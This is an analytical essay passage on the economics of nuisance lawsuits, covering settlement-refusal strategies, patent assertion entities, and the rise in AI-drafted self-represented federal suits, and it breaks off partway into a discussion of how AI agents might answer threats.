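According to Wainwright, the Insurance Corporation of British Columbia (ICBC), a public car insurer, offered a set sum for every soft-tissue injury, such as a strained neck, and went to court with anyone who wanted a different amount. The sum was $6,500 in 2005. ICBC forbade its claims adjusters to negotiate, and it mostly used prepaid lawyers on its own staff.

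An adjuster with no authority to raise an offer can't give in, so the rule made ICBC's refusal believable. But ICBC refused only to pay more than the set sum, so someone who faked a sore neck convincingly could still collect $6,500 without bluffing about going to trial.

The policy was harder on people with larger claims. Suppose a claimant was certain to win $10,000 but would spend $5,000 on a lawsuit. A trial would leave them with $5,000, so they would accept the $6,500. Only people with claims above $11,500 would do better by suing. Wainwright says the policy greatly increased the cost of recovering damages after minor crashes.

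To judge whether the policy reduced false claims, we would need to know how many claimants took the money, how many sued, how many gave up, and how badly each was hurt. The policy is better evidence that a large insurer can make its refusal to settle believable than that refusing stops nuisance claims.

### Asking the court to bar a settlement

A one-off defendant has no reputation to build and no legal department. In *A Solution to the Problem of Nuisance Suits* (2004; published in a journal in 2006), Rosenberg and Shavell proposed a way for such defendants to commit to not settling. Any defendant could ask the court not to enforce a settlement of the case, and could not later withdraw the request.

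A defendant who settles is paying for the plaintiff's enforceable promise to drop the claim. If no court will enforce that promise, the plaintiff could take the $180 and keep suing, so the defendant won't pay. The plaintiff in the running example must then either withdraw or go to trial at an expected loss of $90, and so withdraws. A plaintiff who foresees this won't spend $25 to file.

The argument works only if the plaintiff withdraws before the defendant has paid for a defence. If the plaintiff waits until the defendant has spent $200 and then withdraws, the defendant would have done better to pay the $180. But waiting earns the plaintiff nothing, so even a few dollars' worth of paperwork should make a plaintiff who cares only about money withdraw at once.

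The parties might also evade the bar by hiding the payment in an unrelated contract. Sichelman notes that the bar would have no effect if they could do this reliably.

### The sound claims a bar would stop

Sichelman's main objection is that defendants would use the bar against every plaintiff who would lose money at trial, including those in the right. Without the bar, the plaintiff with a 70 per cent chance of winning $300 settles for $200. With it, that plaintiff would get nothing, just like the one with a 1 per cent chance.

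In Sichelman's example, a musician sells her songs online for $1 each, and a company copies them and sells them for 50 cents. She loses $45,000 in profits and is almost certain to win, but a trial would cost each side $50,000. Sichelman concludes that the bar would stop her from suing and leave the company unpunished.

The objection holds, but his figures need a small change. In Rosenberg and Shavell's original game, the defendant must pay for a defence first, and this company would rather lose $45,000 by default than spend $50,000 on a defence, so she could file and wait to win. If a defence cost $40,000, the company would pay for it, and the bar would leave her with nothing instead of a $40,000 settlement.

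Even a plaintiff who would probably lose may have a claim that ought to settle. Sichelman imagines an oil spill that causes $10 million in damage, with a 40 per cent chance that a jury would find the crew negligent. Shavell's own work on accident law implies that a $4 million payment would give the ship's owner the right incentive to be careful. If a trial would cost the plaintiff $15 million, only a settlement can produce that payment.

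The bar would also fail to stop some very weak claims. A plaintiff with a 0.5 per cent chance of winning $1 billion and costs of $4 million expects to gain $1 million at trial, and so would not withdraw just because settlement was barred.

How much harm the bar would do depends partly on how settlement affects behaviour before any dispute. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, identifies two opposing effects. Settlement makes suing more attractive to plaintiffs, which gives potential defendants more reason to avoid causing harm. But it also reduces what being at fault costs defendants, which weakens that incentive. For a sound claim that isn't worth taking to trial, the bar removes the first effect entirely, because the plaintiff no longer sues.

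Kozel and Rosenberg (2004), in *Solving the Nuisance-Value Settlement Problem*, propose a remedy that depends more on merit. Courts would refuse to enforce any settlement until a judge had reviewed the claim at summary judgment, when a case can be decided without a trial. The musician could settle after passing that review, but the plaintiff with a worthless claim could not get an enforceable settlement. The rule would also apply to worthless defences, which can wear down a plaintiff with a good claim. However, people with sound claims would have to pay for the review before they could settle.

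Sichelman concedes that the settlement bar may still be better than making losers pay, and asks for evidence from patent and malpractice cases before anyone adopts it. His caution seems right. A court could limit the bar to claims that are unlikely to win, but it would then have to examine the merits, and the bar was meant to avoid that expense.

### A plaintiff who enjoys the expense

Some plaintiffs want the defendant to suffer. Guha (2016), in *Malicious Litigation*, gives the example of two rival event-management companies in California. The head of one company said its rival had sued to tie up the company's resources and drive it out of business, and the court agreed. Guha measures malice by how much a plaintiff values each dollar the defendant loses.

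In the running example, a plaintiff can spend $25 to file, wait for the defendant to spend $200 on a defence, and then withdraw. This is worthwhile for anyone who values each dollar the defendant loses at more than 12.5 cents ($25 divided by $200). The settlement bar doesn't deter such a plaintiff, who gains from the defendant's losses without a settlement.

Malice also increases the settlement when the law allows one. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, an ordinary plaintiff gets $100. A plaintiff who values each dollar the defendant loses at 50 cents would get $100 worth of satisfaction from filing and withdrawing, so won't settle for less than about $67. The two sides then settle for about $133.

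Guha would combine the bar with a rule requiring the plaintiff to go to trial if the defendant bars a settlement and then defends the case. In the running example, the plaintiff would then spend a total of $125, recover an average of $10, and cost the defendant an average of $210. Only someone who valued each dollar the defendant lost at more than about 55 cents would file. The combination stops more malicious plaintiffs than the bar alone, but the most malicious would still sue.

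The defendant may be malicious too. A defendant who enjoys seeing the plaintiff waste money has a believable reason to refuse to settle, even in a single case. Guha finds that this keeps some malicious plaintiffs from filing, while the most malicious sue anyway and go to trial. Settlements can then fail even when both sides know all the facts.

### Whom a refusal can deter

A policy of refusing to settle deters only people who hear about it before they file. A plaintiff who learns of it after filing has already spent the $25 and loses nothing more by demanding $180. Lawyers who sue the same company repeatedly will learn of the policy quickly, but someone who sues once, without a lawyer, may never have heard of it.

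Refusing to settle also works only if the threatener wants money. Rasmusen lists plaintiffs who sue for publicity, and opponents of a building project who use the delay to lobby for a change in the law. A defendant who refuses to settle may give these plaintiffs the publicity or delay they want.

The hardest case is a defendant who can't tell weak claims from sound ones. Suppose a company expects 100 suits. Sixty come from people with a 70 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and 40 come from people with worthless claims that look just as sound. Settling with everyone for $675 costs $67,500. If the company refuses to settle with anyone and this deters the worthless claims, it spends $54,000 on 60 trials.

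Once only the sound claimants are left, however, the company could settle with them for $40,500. If it did, the worthless claims would return, so it has to keep taking sound claims to trial. Each trial costs the company $225 more than a settlement would and leaves a deserving claimant $225 worse off.

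## Patent demand letters and the evidence that targets pay

A company that settles with everyone leaves no record of which claims were worthless, so it is hard to find out how often nuisance suits succeed in practice. Schwartz (2003), in *Can Suits with Negative Expected Value Really Be Profitable?*, challenged the widespread belief that plaintiffs get too much in settlements for claims without merit, objecting that nobody had justified it systematically. Models like Rosenberg and Shavell's contain no data on how many worthless claims lead to a settlement.

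A successful bluff produces very little evidence. The target pays, the plaintiff drops the claim, and no court rules on the merits. If the target in the running example pays $180, an outsider can't tell whether the claim had a 1 per cent chance of winning $1,000 or a 90 per cent chance of winning $200.

The best evidence of whether a plaintiff is bluffing is what it does when a target refuses to pay. A plaintiff who drops every suit that a defendant contests was probably bluffing, as was the patent owner who sued nearly 500 small companies. Settlement amounts can also show whether targets pay to avoid the cost of a defence. If they do, the same claim should bring in more from a target whose defence would cost more. Patent disputes provide more evidence than most, because a US regulator has made some of the firms that bring them hand over confidential records.

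### How a patent becomes a demand

A patent assertion entity (PAE), which critics call a patent troll, buys patents and demands money from companies that it says are using the inventions. It makes no products. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered 22 PAEs to provide records for January 2009 to September 2014. In that period, they and their affiliates sent 2,274 demands, brought 3,895 cases and granted 2,715 licences for about $4 billion, according to the FTC's *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016).

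Most of these firms were what the FTC calls Litigation PAEs, which typically work as follows.

1. The PAE sets up a company to hold one small group of patents, often fewer than ten. The company usually has no office or full-time employees.
2. It pays the seller with a share of future income instead of cash, and hires lawyers on contingency. The lawyers' share often rises the longer a case lasts.
3. It sues businesses that may be using the patented technology, often without sending a letter first.
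4. The defendant buys a licence for a single payment, usually of less than $300,000. Two-thirds of the cases that settle do so within a year.

The four Portfolio PAEs in the study raised money from investors, bought patents by the hundred or thousand, and usually negotiated without suing.

| | Litigation PAEs | Portfolio PAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Patents covered by a licence | Fewer than 10 in 90% of licences | More than 1,000 in 75% of licences |
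| Licences that followed a lawsuit | 93% | 29% |
| Price of a licence | Below $300,000 in 77% of cases | Above $1 million in 65% of cases |
| Share of all licences | 91% | 9% |
| Share of all revenue | 20% | 80% |

A Litigation PAE needs very little money to sue, but defending the suit may cost its target a lot. In a survey by an association of patent lawyers, the cost of defending such a suit to the end of discovery ranged from $300,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the sum at stake. Although answering the complaint may be cheap, as Bone objected, discovery then costs the defendant far more than the PAE, which has few documents to hand over. The defendant also can't countersue for infringement, because the PAE makes nothing.

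Many targets are also poorly placed to judge the claim. About one in six businesses that received demands were retailers, and most of the demands sent to them concerned technology they used but had not made, such as inventory systems. The FTC also found that 73 per cent of defendants faced only one case from any PAE in the study, so most had little to gain from a reputation for refusing to settle. They would have had trouble checking the PAE's reputation, because the name of the company that sued them often did not show who controlled it.

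### Why a small claim may need a lawsuit

*A Theory of Pre-litigation Settlement and Patent Assertion Entities* (He, 2018) offers an explanation for why Litigation PAEs pay to sue when a demand letter costs almost nothing. In the model, only the plaintiff initially knows what the claim is worth. If the target refuses a demand, the plaintiff can sue or give up. If the plaintiff sues, the target spends money on a response and learns the claim's true value. The two sides then settle for that value, provided the plaintiff would be willing to go to trial.

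Suppose that filing costs the plaintiff $25, responding costs the target $200, and a trial would cost each side another $100. Claims are worth anything from $0 to $1,000, with every value equally likely. Every plaintiff with a claim worth up to $250 sends the same demand for $225, and the target pays. This includes plaintiffs with claims worth less than $100, who would not go to trial and so would have no reason to file if the target refused to pay.

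Four in ten of these demands are empty threats. The other six would lead to lawsuits that cost the target $375 on average ($175 to settle and $200 to respond). Refusing therefore costs the target $225 on average, the same as the demand. The plaintiff in the running example, whose claim is worth $10, collects $225 without filing anything. A plaintiff with a claim worth $600 goes straight to court and ends up with $575.

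Demand letters stop working if no claim can be worth more than, say, $190. Too few threats are then credible for the target to pay as much as the best claimants could get by suing, so those claimants sue and the target ignores everyone else. On this account, Portfolio PAEs can collect by letter because some of their claims may be very large, while Litigation PAEs have to file suit before targets take them seriously.

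He's model also allows an outcome in which targets ignore all letters. In the example, refusing costs a target $225 on average, the same as paying. He focuses on the outcome in which letters work, arguing that a sophisticated target would recognise a reasonable demand.

Some of the model's results are awkward for reformers. In the example, doubling the filing cost to $50 cuts the share of claims that reach court from 75 to 64 per cent but raises the amount demanded in the letters to about $312. Reducing the target's cost of responding from $200 to $190 makes the letters fail, and 90 per cent of claims then go to court.

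The FTC saw no sign that the firms it studied collected small licence fees through letters alone. But it had deliberately favoured firms with many patents and lawsuits when choosing its sample, so it could easily have missed firms that only send letters. The FTC had already taken action against one such firm, MPHJ Technology Investments. According to the FTC's complaint, MPHJ sent more than 9,000 letters to small businesses falsely claiming that many others had agreed to pay thousands of dollars for a licence. Later letters threatened an imminent lawsuit against anyone who didn't reply, but MPHJ never filed one.

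### What a small licence fee means

A typical Litigation PAE licence costs less than even the lowest estimate of the cost of a defence, so the FTC called these firms' behaviour "consistent with nuisance litigation". McSweeny (2016), one of its commissioners, thought this relationship between licence prices and defence costs was probably not a coincidence.

Written Description (2016), a patent law blog, accepted that there were many nuisance suits but pointed out that many patents are not worth much. A licensing executive quoted in PLI's *FTC report has no harsh words for patent trolls* knew of patents whose owners charged $25,000 for a licence and did not mean it as a nuisance payment. The Heritage Foundation's *The FTC’s PAE Study Recommendations* complained that the $300,000 benchmark came from a single survey.

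The objection to the benchmark is the weaker one, because the FTC used the bottom of the survey's range and any higher figure would put even more licences below the cost of a defence. The point about cheap patents is harder to answer. Rosenberg and Shavell's model and He's model both predict quick lawsuits that end in small payments. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, the payment depends on the cost of a defence. In He's, a filed suit settles for what the claim is worth, so a small payment means a small claim. Telling which model is closer to the truth would require comparing what different targets paid for the same patent, and the FTC did not publish those figures.

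The outcomes of the other cases help only a little. PAEs won damages in only three of the roughly 3,400 cases that had ended, but few lawsuits of any kind reach a trial. About a quarter of the Litigation PAEs' finished cases produced no licence, though the PAEs may have dropped some of them after learning that the defendant wasn't using the invention.

### Whom these firms sue

In *Patent Trolls*, Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019) looked for signs of opportunism in the choice of targets. They matched patent suits from 2005 to 2015 with the accounts of publicly traded American companies. In an average year, PAEs and small inventors sued 8.6 per cent of the companies. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's cash raised the chance of such a suit by 7.4 percentage points, almost doubling it.

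The plaintiffs seemed to care little where a company's money came from. Higher profits in a business line unrelated to the patent raised the chance of a suit almost as much as higher profits in the line accused of infringement. Cash did not make a company more likely to face a patent suit from a manufacturer or a small inventor, although anyone enforcing a good patent would also want a defendant who could pay. It also did not make a company more likely to be sued over an injury, a contract or its treatment of workers.

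This is good evidence that PAEs look for money, but weaker evidence that they look for nuisance settlements. The median company in the data held $40 million in cash and could easily have paid $300,000. A plaintiff who only wanted a payment of that size would have little reason to prefer a company with $500 million. Choosing the richest targets makes more sense for a plaintiff hoping for a large award.

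Two other findings relate more directly to the cost of resisting. Companies tied up in many other lawsuits were about 19 per cent more likely to be sued, and companies with larger teams of patent lawyers were about 7 per cent less likely. Wainwright's argument about prepaid lawyers predicts this pattern.

Cohen and colleagues also compared companies that settled or lost with companies that won or had their cases dismissed. Over the next two years, the companies that settled or lost spent about 20 per cent less on research than one would expect from the other group's spending, an average difference of about $164 million a year.

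A licence fee of less than $300,000 can't by itself explain a drop of that size. The companies may have paid much more than the FTC's typical licensee, or cut back because they expected more suits. They may also have settled because their research was already in trouble. The last explanation is less likely because research spending in the two groups had moved together before the suits, but Cohen and colleagues accept that an unmeasured difference could explain both the settlements and the cuts.

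### How much reaches the inventor

Defenders of PAEs say they create a market for inventors who can't enforce their patents alone. An inventor with a sound claim worth $200,000 can't credibly threaten a trial that would cost $1 million. A firm that sues a dozen companies over the same patent can spread the cost of proving that the patent is valid. Companies that expect such suits also have less reason to use an inventor's work without paying.

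The FTC's records partly support this defence. Portfolio PAEs often paid sellers a large sum up front, which left investors with the risk. Almost all the Litigation PAEs shared income with at least some of their patent sellers. In some agreements the seller chose whom to sue and received most of the proceeds, but in others most of the money went to lawyers or investors. The firms' records were too inconsistent for the FTC to work out how much inventors received overall.

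Cohen and colleagues cite a 2011 estimate that only five cents of every dollar in damages reached inventors. They also found that individual inventors' share of new patents did not rise in fields where these suits were common. Both findings weaken the case that PAEs encourage invention. But they are little evidence of whether the claims were sound, since a middleman can keep 95 cents of every dollar paid on a valid patent.

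### Cheaper review and bad-faith letters

Since 2012, a company accused of infringement has been able to ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the US Patent Office, to cancel the patent. This costs less than a full trial, but paying a $50,000 demand usually costs even less.

Review threatens a PAE mainly because if one defendant gets a patent cancelled, the PAE can no longer use it against anyone. Firms that make no products sue over each patent an average of 13 times, compared with about three times for manufacturers. But review did not quickly drive these firms out of business. In the data Cohen and colleagues used, PAEs filed 3,319 suits in 2012 and 3,613 in 2015.

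In 2025 the Patent Office began using its discretion to reject more requests to review patents, in some cases because the patent had been in force for years. This probably helps patent assertion entities (PAEs), since Cohen and colleagues found that firms that make no products sue over patents about 25 per cent older than the ones manufacturers sue over.

States have focused on the letters. Vermont passed the first law against bad-faith patent demands in 2013, and most other states followed. Vermont's law lets a business that receives such a letter sue the sender. A court can treat it as a sign of bad faith if the letter doesn't identify the patent or explain how the business infringes it. Cohen and colleagues thought letters were already in decline, partly because of such laws. But the FTC warned that rules about letters would not be enough, because most PAEs sue before they collect. Courts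 can award fees in those suits, and the awards became easier to win after *Octane Fitness*.

Some targets almost certainly do pay just to avoid the cost of a defence. The owner who dropped every contested suit had already collected from many others, and few of them can have paid because the patent was strong. Nobody has measured how common this is among the thousands of licences that PAEs sell. One FTC proposal could help to show this by having PAEs set out their claims early, so that defendants spend less on discovery. Licence fees should then fall if targets are paying to avoid legal costs, but barely change if they are paying what the patents are worth.

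## What happens when AI makes suing nearly free

The patent firms in the FTC's study relied on contingency lawyers, who took cases only when they expected to be paid. A plaintiff who drafts a complaint with an AI model needs neither a lawyer nor a funder, so no one else has to believe the claim is worth bringing. An injured person who has been turned down by every lawyer can now produce a passable complaint in an evening.

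### The rise in self-represented suits

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts from fiscal year 2005 onward, excluding prisoners' petitions and mass litigation. They matched these to 46 million docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing. For almost two decades, about 11 per cent of cases had a self-represented party. The share was 11.4 per cent in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025.

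The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs without lawyers, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. Lawyers filed about as many cases as before, so most of the new suits probably did not replace suits that lawyers would have filed.

Shah and Levy grouped 86 types of case by how often people sued without a lawyer before AI. Self-representation rose sharply in the types where it was already common, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely changed in the others, which include patents, product liability and insurance. Much of the early work in a civil rights case is writing a clear account of what happened. A patent case needs experts and long discovery, which a chatbot can't supply.

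The new suits were about as likely as earlier ones to end within 180 days, but more happened in that time. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 per cent more early docket entries per court than before AI, mostly because there were more cases. Entries per case rose by 38 per cent, from 16.9 to 23.3. They also rose by 23 per cent in cases with lawyers, who may be using AI to write more too.

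Shah and Levy found no clear change in the quality of the claims. Judges dismissed 63 per cent of the self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, up from 60 per cent before AI, and 23 per cent settled, up from 20 per cent. But these outcomes could hide a decline in quality, because self-represented plaintiffs already did so badly. They lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

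Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023, 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and too few from people without lawyers, so AI use among people without lawyers could be well above 18 per cent.

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive. Everyone gained access to the same AI models at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. They claim that the rise is hard to explain without AI, but not that they have proved AI caused it.

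### Signs that drafting was the obstacle

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) used prisoners as a comparison group. By fiscal 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison is imperfect because about nine in ten prisoners already sued without a lawyer, which left little room for an increase. However, comparing odds instead of percentages also showed a clear rise relative to prisoners' petitions.

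Their figures by type of case fit the idea that AI helps most where a plaintiff has to write a complaint from scratch.

| Type of federal case | Plaintiffs without a lawyer, 2010–2022 average | Plaintiffs without a lawyer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other claims under statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Injury and other torts | 7.9% | 10.3% |
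| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Social security | 6.4% | 4.0% |

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found no rise in filings in California's small claims courts. Lawyers cannot appear there and the complaint is a one-page form, so AI saves a plaintiff very little work. A person with a $1,000 claim like the one in the running example would probably use such a court.

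Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, reached similar totals from about 2.8 million filings. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 per cent after it, and reached 22.3 per cent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. All three studies use much the same court records, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in self-represented complaints, such as unusually even sentence lengths. After allowing for false alarms, about 14 per cent of the complaints not written on a court form showed such signs. Self-represented filings rose by 55 per cent, so either the method misses a lot of AI use or AI explains only part of the rise.

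*Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted 49 per cent more self-represented employment suits in 2025 than in 2024. Self-represented federal housing discrimination suits rose by 69 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. Shah and Levy's count of all self-represented cases grew by 32 per cent in fiscal 2025. Fisher Phillips sells defence work, so it has a reason to publicise such figures, but they agree with the court data on which types of case are growing.

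Most American lawsuits are filed in state courts, but there is much less evidence about them. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil suits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases. The researchers believe theirs is the first such measurement in state trial courts.

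### Whose costs fall most

In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, a nuisance suit is worth filing when *f* < min(*b*, *w*). AI can reduce the filing cost *f*, the defence cost *b* and the plaintiff's trial cost *a*, which determines whether the threat of a trial is credible. The table shows what happens to the running example, a claim with a 1 per cent chance of winning $1,000, when different costs fall by 90 per cent.

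| What becomes 90 per cent cheaper | *f* | *a* | *b* | Most the target will pay | Plaintiff's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25 | $100 | $200 | $200 | $175 |
| Filing | $2.50 | $100 | $200 | $200 | $197.50 |
| Filing and the plaintiff's trial | $2.50 | $10 | $200 | $210 | $207.50 |
| The defence | $25 | $100 | $20 | $20 | No suit |
| Everything | $2.50 | $10 | $20 | $30 | $27.50 |

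A plaintiff who spends $25 on each claim, demands $180 and drops the case after a refusal needs about one target in seven to pay to break even. If the cost falls to $2.50 a claim, one in 72 is enough. The saving adds only $22.50 to the profit from a successful claim, but it lets the plaintiff afford far more refusals, so a defendant's reputation for refusing to settle deters fewer people.

Cheaper trials help people with sound claims first. The plaintiff with a 70 per cent chance of winning $300 can credibly threaten a trial once its $250 cost falls by 16 per cent, and the settlement then rises from $200 to $300. The plaintiff with the weak claim in the running example can't credibly threaten a trial until the cost of their trial has fallen by 90 per cent, to $10.

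A cheaper defence reduces what every nuisance plaintiff can collect. If both sides' costs fall equally, suing remains profitable, but each settlement is much smaller. A plaintiff who used to make $175 from one suit would need seven successful suits to make as much. AI could therefore lead to more suits and smaller settlements.

### The costs that remain

The filing fee doesn't fall when drafting becomes cheaper. Filing a federal suit costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts, according to Shah and Levy. Suppose a plaintiff sues many targets, demands $5,000 from each, and drops the suit if the target refuses. If a lawyer spends 12 hours on each complaint at $250 an hour, each suit costs $3,405, and the plaintiff breaks even if 68 per cent of targets pay. If AI drafts the complaints for nothing, the break-even share falls to about 8 per cent.

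The filing fee deters small demands more than large ones, since anyone who pays $405 to file loses money on a $200 settlement. The surge did not come mainly from people whose fees were waived, as Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42 to 36 per cent.

The plaintiff's own time also limits how far AI can lower the cost of a trial. An AI model can draft motions and suggest questions for witnesses, but the plaintiff still has to attend. For someone who values an hour at $20, an expected award of $10 justifies at most half an hour of effort. Few claims as weak as the one in the running example will therefore become worth taking to trial, unless the plaintiff enjoys litigation.

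These limits can change the result. Suppose that $20 of the $25 filing cost is a court fee and that $50 of the plaintiff's $100 trial cost is the value of their time. If everything else becomes 90 per cent cheaper for both sides, filing costs $20.50 and a trial costs the plaintiff $55. The plaintiff still would not go to trial, and the target will pay no more than the $20 cost of a defence, so the plaintiff would lose 50 cents by suing.

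There is little sign that defence costs have fallen that far. Hourly rates at the largest American firms rose by about 9 per cent in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, and other firms charged roughly $600 an hour. At that rate, 40 minutes of a lawyer's time costs about as much as the federal filing fee. The best AI system in an October 2026 test fully completed only about a quarter of the complex legal tasks it was given, so a defence lawyer still has to check the work.

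Longer dockets may be raising defence costs. If the cost of a defence rose in proportion to the number of entries per case, the target in the running example would pay up to $276 instead of $200. This is only a rough estimate, because some entries are the court's own orders and others take a lawyer a few minutes.

Companies that face many similar suits have the best chance of cutting their costs. Lawyers at Stradley Ronon recommend assessing every AI-assisted suit early and in the same way in Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*. An AI model could help by comparing a new complaint with earlier ones and drafting a standard reply, but a small business facing its first lawsuit has no earlier complaints to compare.

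### Nuisance claims and claims that were too expensive to bring

A rise in lawsuits can be good news. According to Arbel's *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), barriers to justice keep people from pursuing most of their legal claims. Even a large increase could therefore consist mostly of sound claims that used to cost too much to bring.

Zhang and colleagues model a claimant who can hire a lawyer, sue alone or give up. Suppose a lawyer would charge $2,500 and win 70 per cent of the time, while a claimant suing alone would put $1,500 worth of effort into drafting and win 40 per cent of the time. Someone with a $3,000 claim would lose $400 on average with a lawyer and $300 alone, so they would give up. If AI halved the drafting effort, they would gain $450 on average by suing alone. Someone with a $5,000 claim, who would have hired a lawyer before, would also do better alone.

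One person might use an AI model to bring a sound claim that would otherwise go unfiled, and another might use it to save a lawyer's fee. A third might use it to file a worthless claim in the hope of a quick payment. All three appear in court statistics as self-represented plaintiffs.

Before 2022, the District of Vermont had about 45 self-represented suits a year. In fiscal 2024, it had more than 1,100. Shah and Levy traced the increase to immigrants asking the court to make the government decide their delayed applications. One popular online guide told applicants to draft the suit with AI and pay a lawyer $150 to review it, for a total of $555 with the filing fee. Shah and Levy regard these claims as legitimate because each applicant had faced a real delay. But the agency can end such a suit by deciding the application, so it has an incentive to put applicants who sue ahead of those who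 wait. It may do so whether or not the delay was unlawful, just as a company may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of a defence.

Other suits look worse. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, Lee (2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage companies describe a wave of complaints with invented citations and long-discredited arguments. A borrower behind on payments may gain from the delay even without a settlement. But an invented citation is poor evidence of a nuisance suit, because a person with a good claim can also trust a chatbot too much.

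Cohen-Sasson compared self-represented complaints that showed signs of AI use with others from the same period. The comparison covers civil rights and other statutory cases in which the plaintiff did not use a court form.

| | Signs of AI | No signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first suit in the data | 79% | 70% |
| Dismissed, among cases that have ended | 61% | 54% |
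| Ended before the defendant answered | 48% | 39% |

The plaintiffs with AI-style complaints won no more often than the others. Their cases were dismissed more often, which suggests that cheaper drafting attracts weaker claims. But AI may also make a reasonable claim look worse by burying the facts under citations. Many recent cases are still open, and those that end early may not be typical.

The large share of first-time plaintiffs is evidence against people making a business of nuisance suits, since they would file repeatedly, like the patent owner who sued nearly 500 companies. The longer dockets are also evidence against nuisance suits, because a plaintiff who gives up at the first refusal leaves a short record. Neither finding rules out a first-time plaintiff who hopes the employer will pay to avoid the trouble.

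There seems to be no direct evidence on what defendants pay AI-assisted plaintiffs. Shah and Levy found that early settlements in self-represented cases rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, mostly because there were more cases. Their data don't include settlement amounts, so a $200 payment to end a nuisance suit counts the same as a $50,000 payment for a real injury. They also omit payments made after a demand letter but before any suit is filed.

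### How courts have responded

When nobody screens claims before they reach court, judges and their staff have to do it. This can protect defendants, because a worthless complaint has no nuisance value if a judge dismisses it before the defendant has hired a lawyer. But the court then bears the cost of screening, which Rosenberg and Shavell's condition doesn't include. Some federal judges have called the growth in AI-assisted suits an "existential threat" to the courts, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*.

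Courts have mostly targeted AI's mistakes. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports more than 1,500 cases involving AI-invented material by July 2026. Judges have imposed harsher penalties as milder ones failed, though *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) criticises them as reactive and uneven. The penalties may discourage some careless plaintiffs for now, but as AI models make fewer mistakes, more worthless claims will have accurate citations and the penalties will catch fewer of them.

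In the Northern District of Texas, anyone who files a document written with AI's help must disclose this on its first page, while New York's state courts discourage such requirements, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. A disclosure shows the defendant that the complaint cost little to write, but it is weak evidence of whether the plaintiff would go to trial. It may also lead a judge or defendant to dismiss a sound claim too quickly.

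Some judges want to limit how much attention AI filings get. In October 2026, Susan Griffin, a British Columbia appeal judge, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to them (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Federal judges in a new group, the Judicial AI Consortium, would rather change how courts manage cases than restrict access (Sherman, *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management*).

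AI could also make the courts' own screening cheaper. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) report in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that California judges have been testing an AI assistant. But interim guidance stops federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule or sending simple cases to lower courts.

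The most relevant experiment concerns default judgments, which give the plaintiff in Rosenberg and Shavell's model the power to demand money. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues checked 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the plaintiff by default. In 4 per cent, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10 per cent the court should have awarded less. They then had 66 law students review cases with and without an AI assistant. The assistant cut errors by up to 62 per cent and time by up to 34 per cent on the requirements that took the most searching through documents.

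Better review would make it safer for a target to ignore a worthless claim. If the court in the running example caught half of these claims before granting a default judgment, ignoring one would cost the target $500 on average, so the target would still pay the $180. The court would have to catch more than 82 per cent before ignoring the demand became cheaper than paying it. The Los Angeles review looked for missing or inconsistent paperwork, which an AI model can help a plaintiff correct. A false story with complete documents would be much harder to catch.

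## How an AI agent should answer a threat that costs nothing

A company that receives hundreds of AI-drafted demands may well let an AI agent answer them. Most research on how such an agent should respond comes from people worried about much worse outcomes than a $180 settlement, such as a war between AI systems. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) counts litigation as a form of bargaining and lists legal settlements among the things AI agents might bargain over. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions criminal prosecution as a "legitimate" threat. Apart from these mentions, the works in this section discuss threats in general, and the figures given here for the $1,000 claim do not come from them.

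### Agents that can bind themselves

Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the result that a rational target can ignore a one-off threat if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than backing down. Clifton's exceptions include two that Schelling described: the threatener may have a reputation for following through, or may have made a commitment that rules out backing down. People also often reject unfair offers even when this costs them money, and AI systems that learn from people might do the same.

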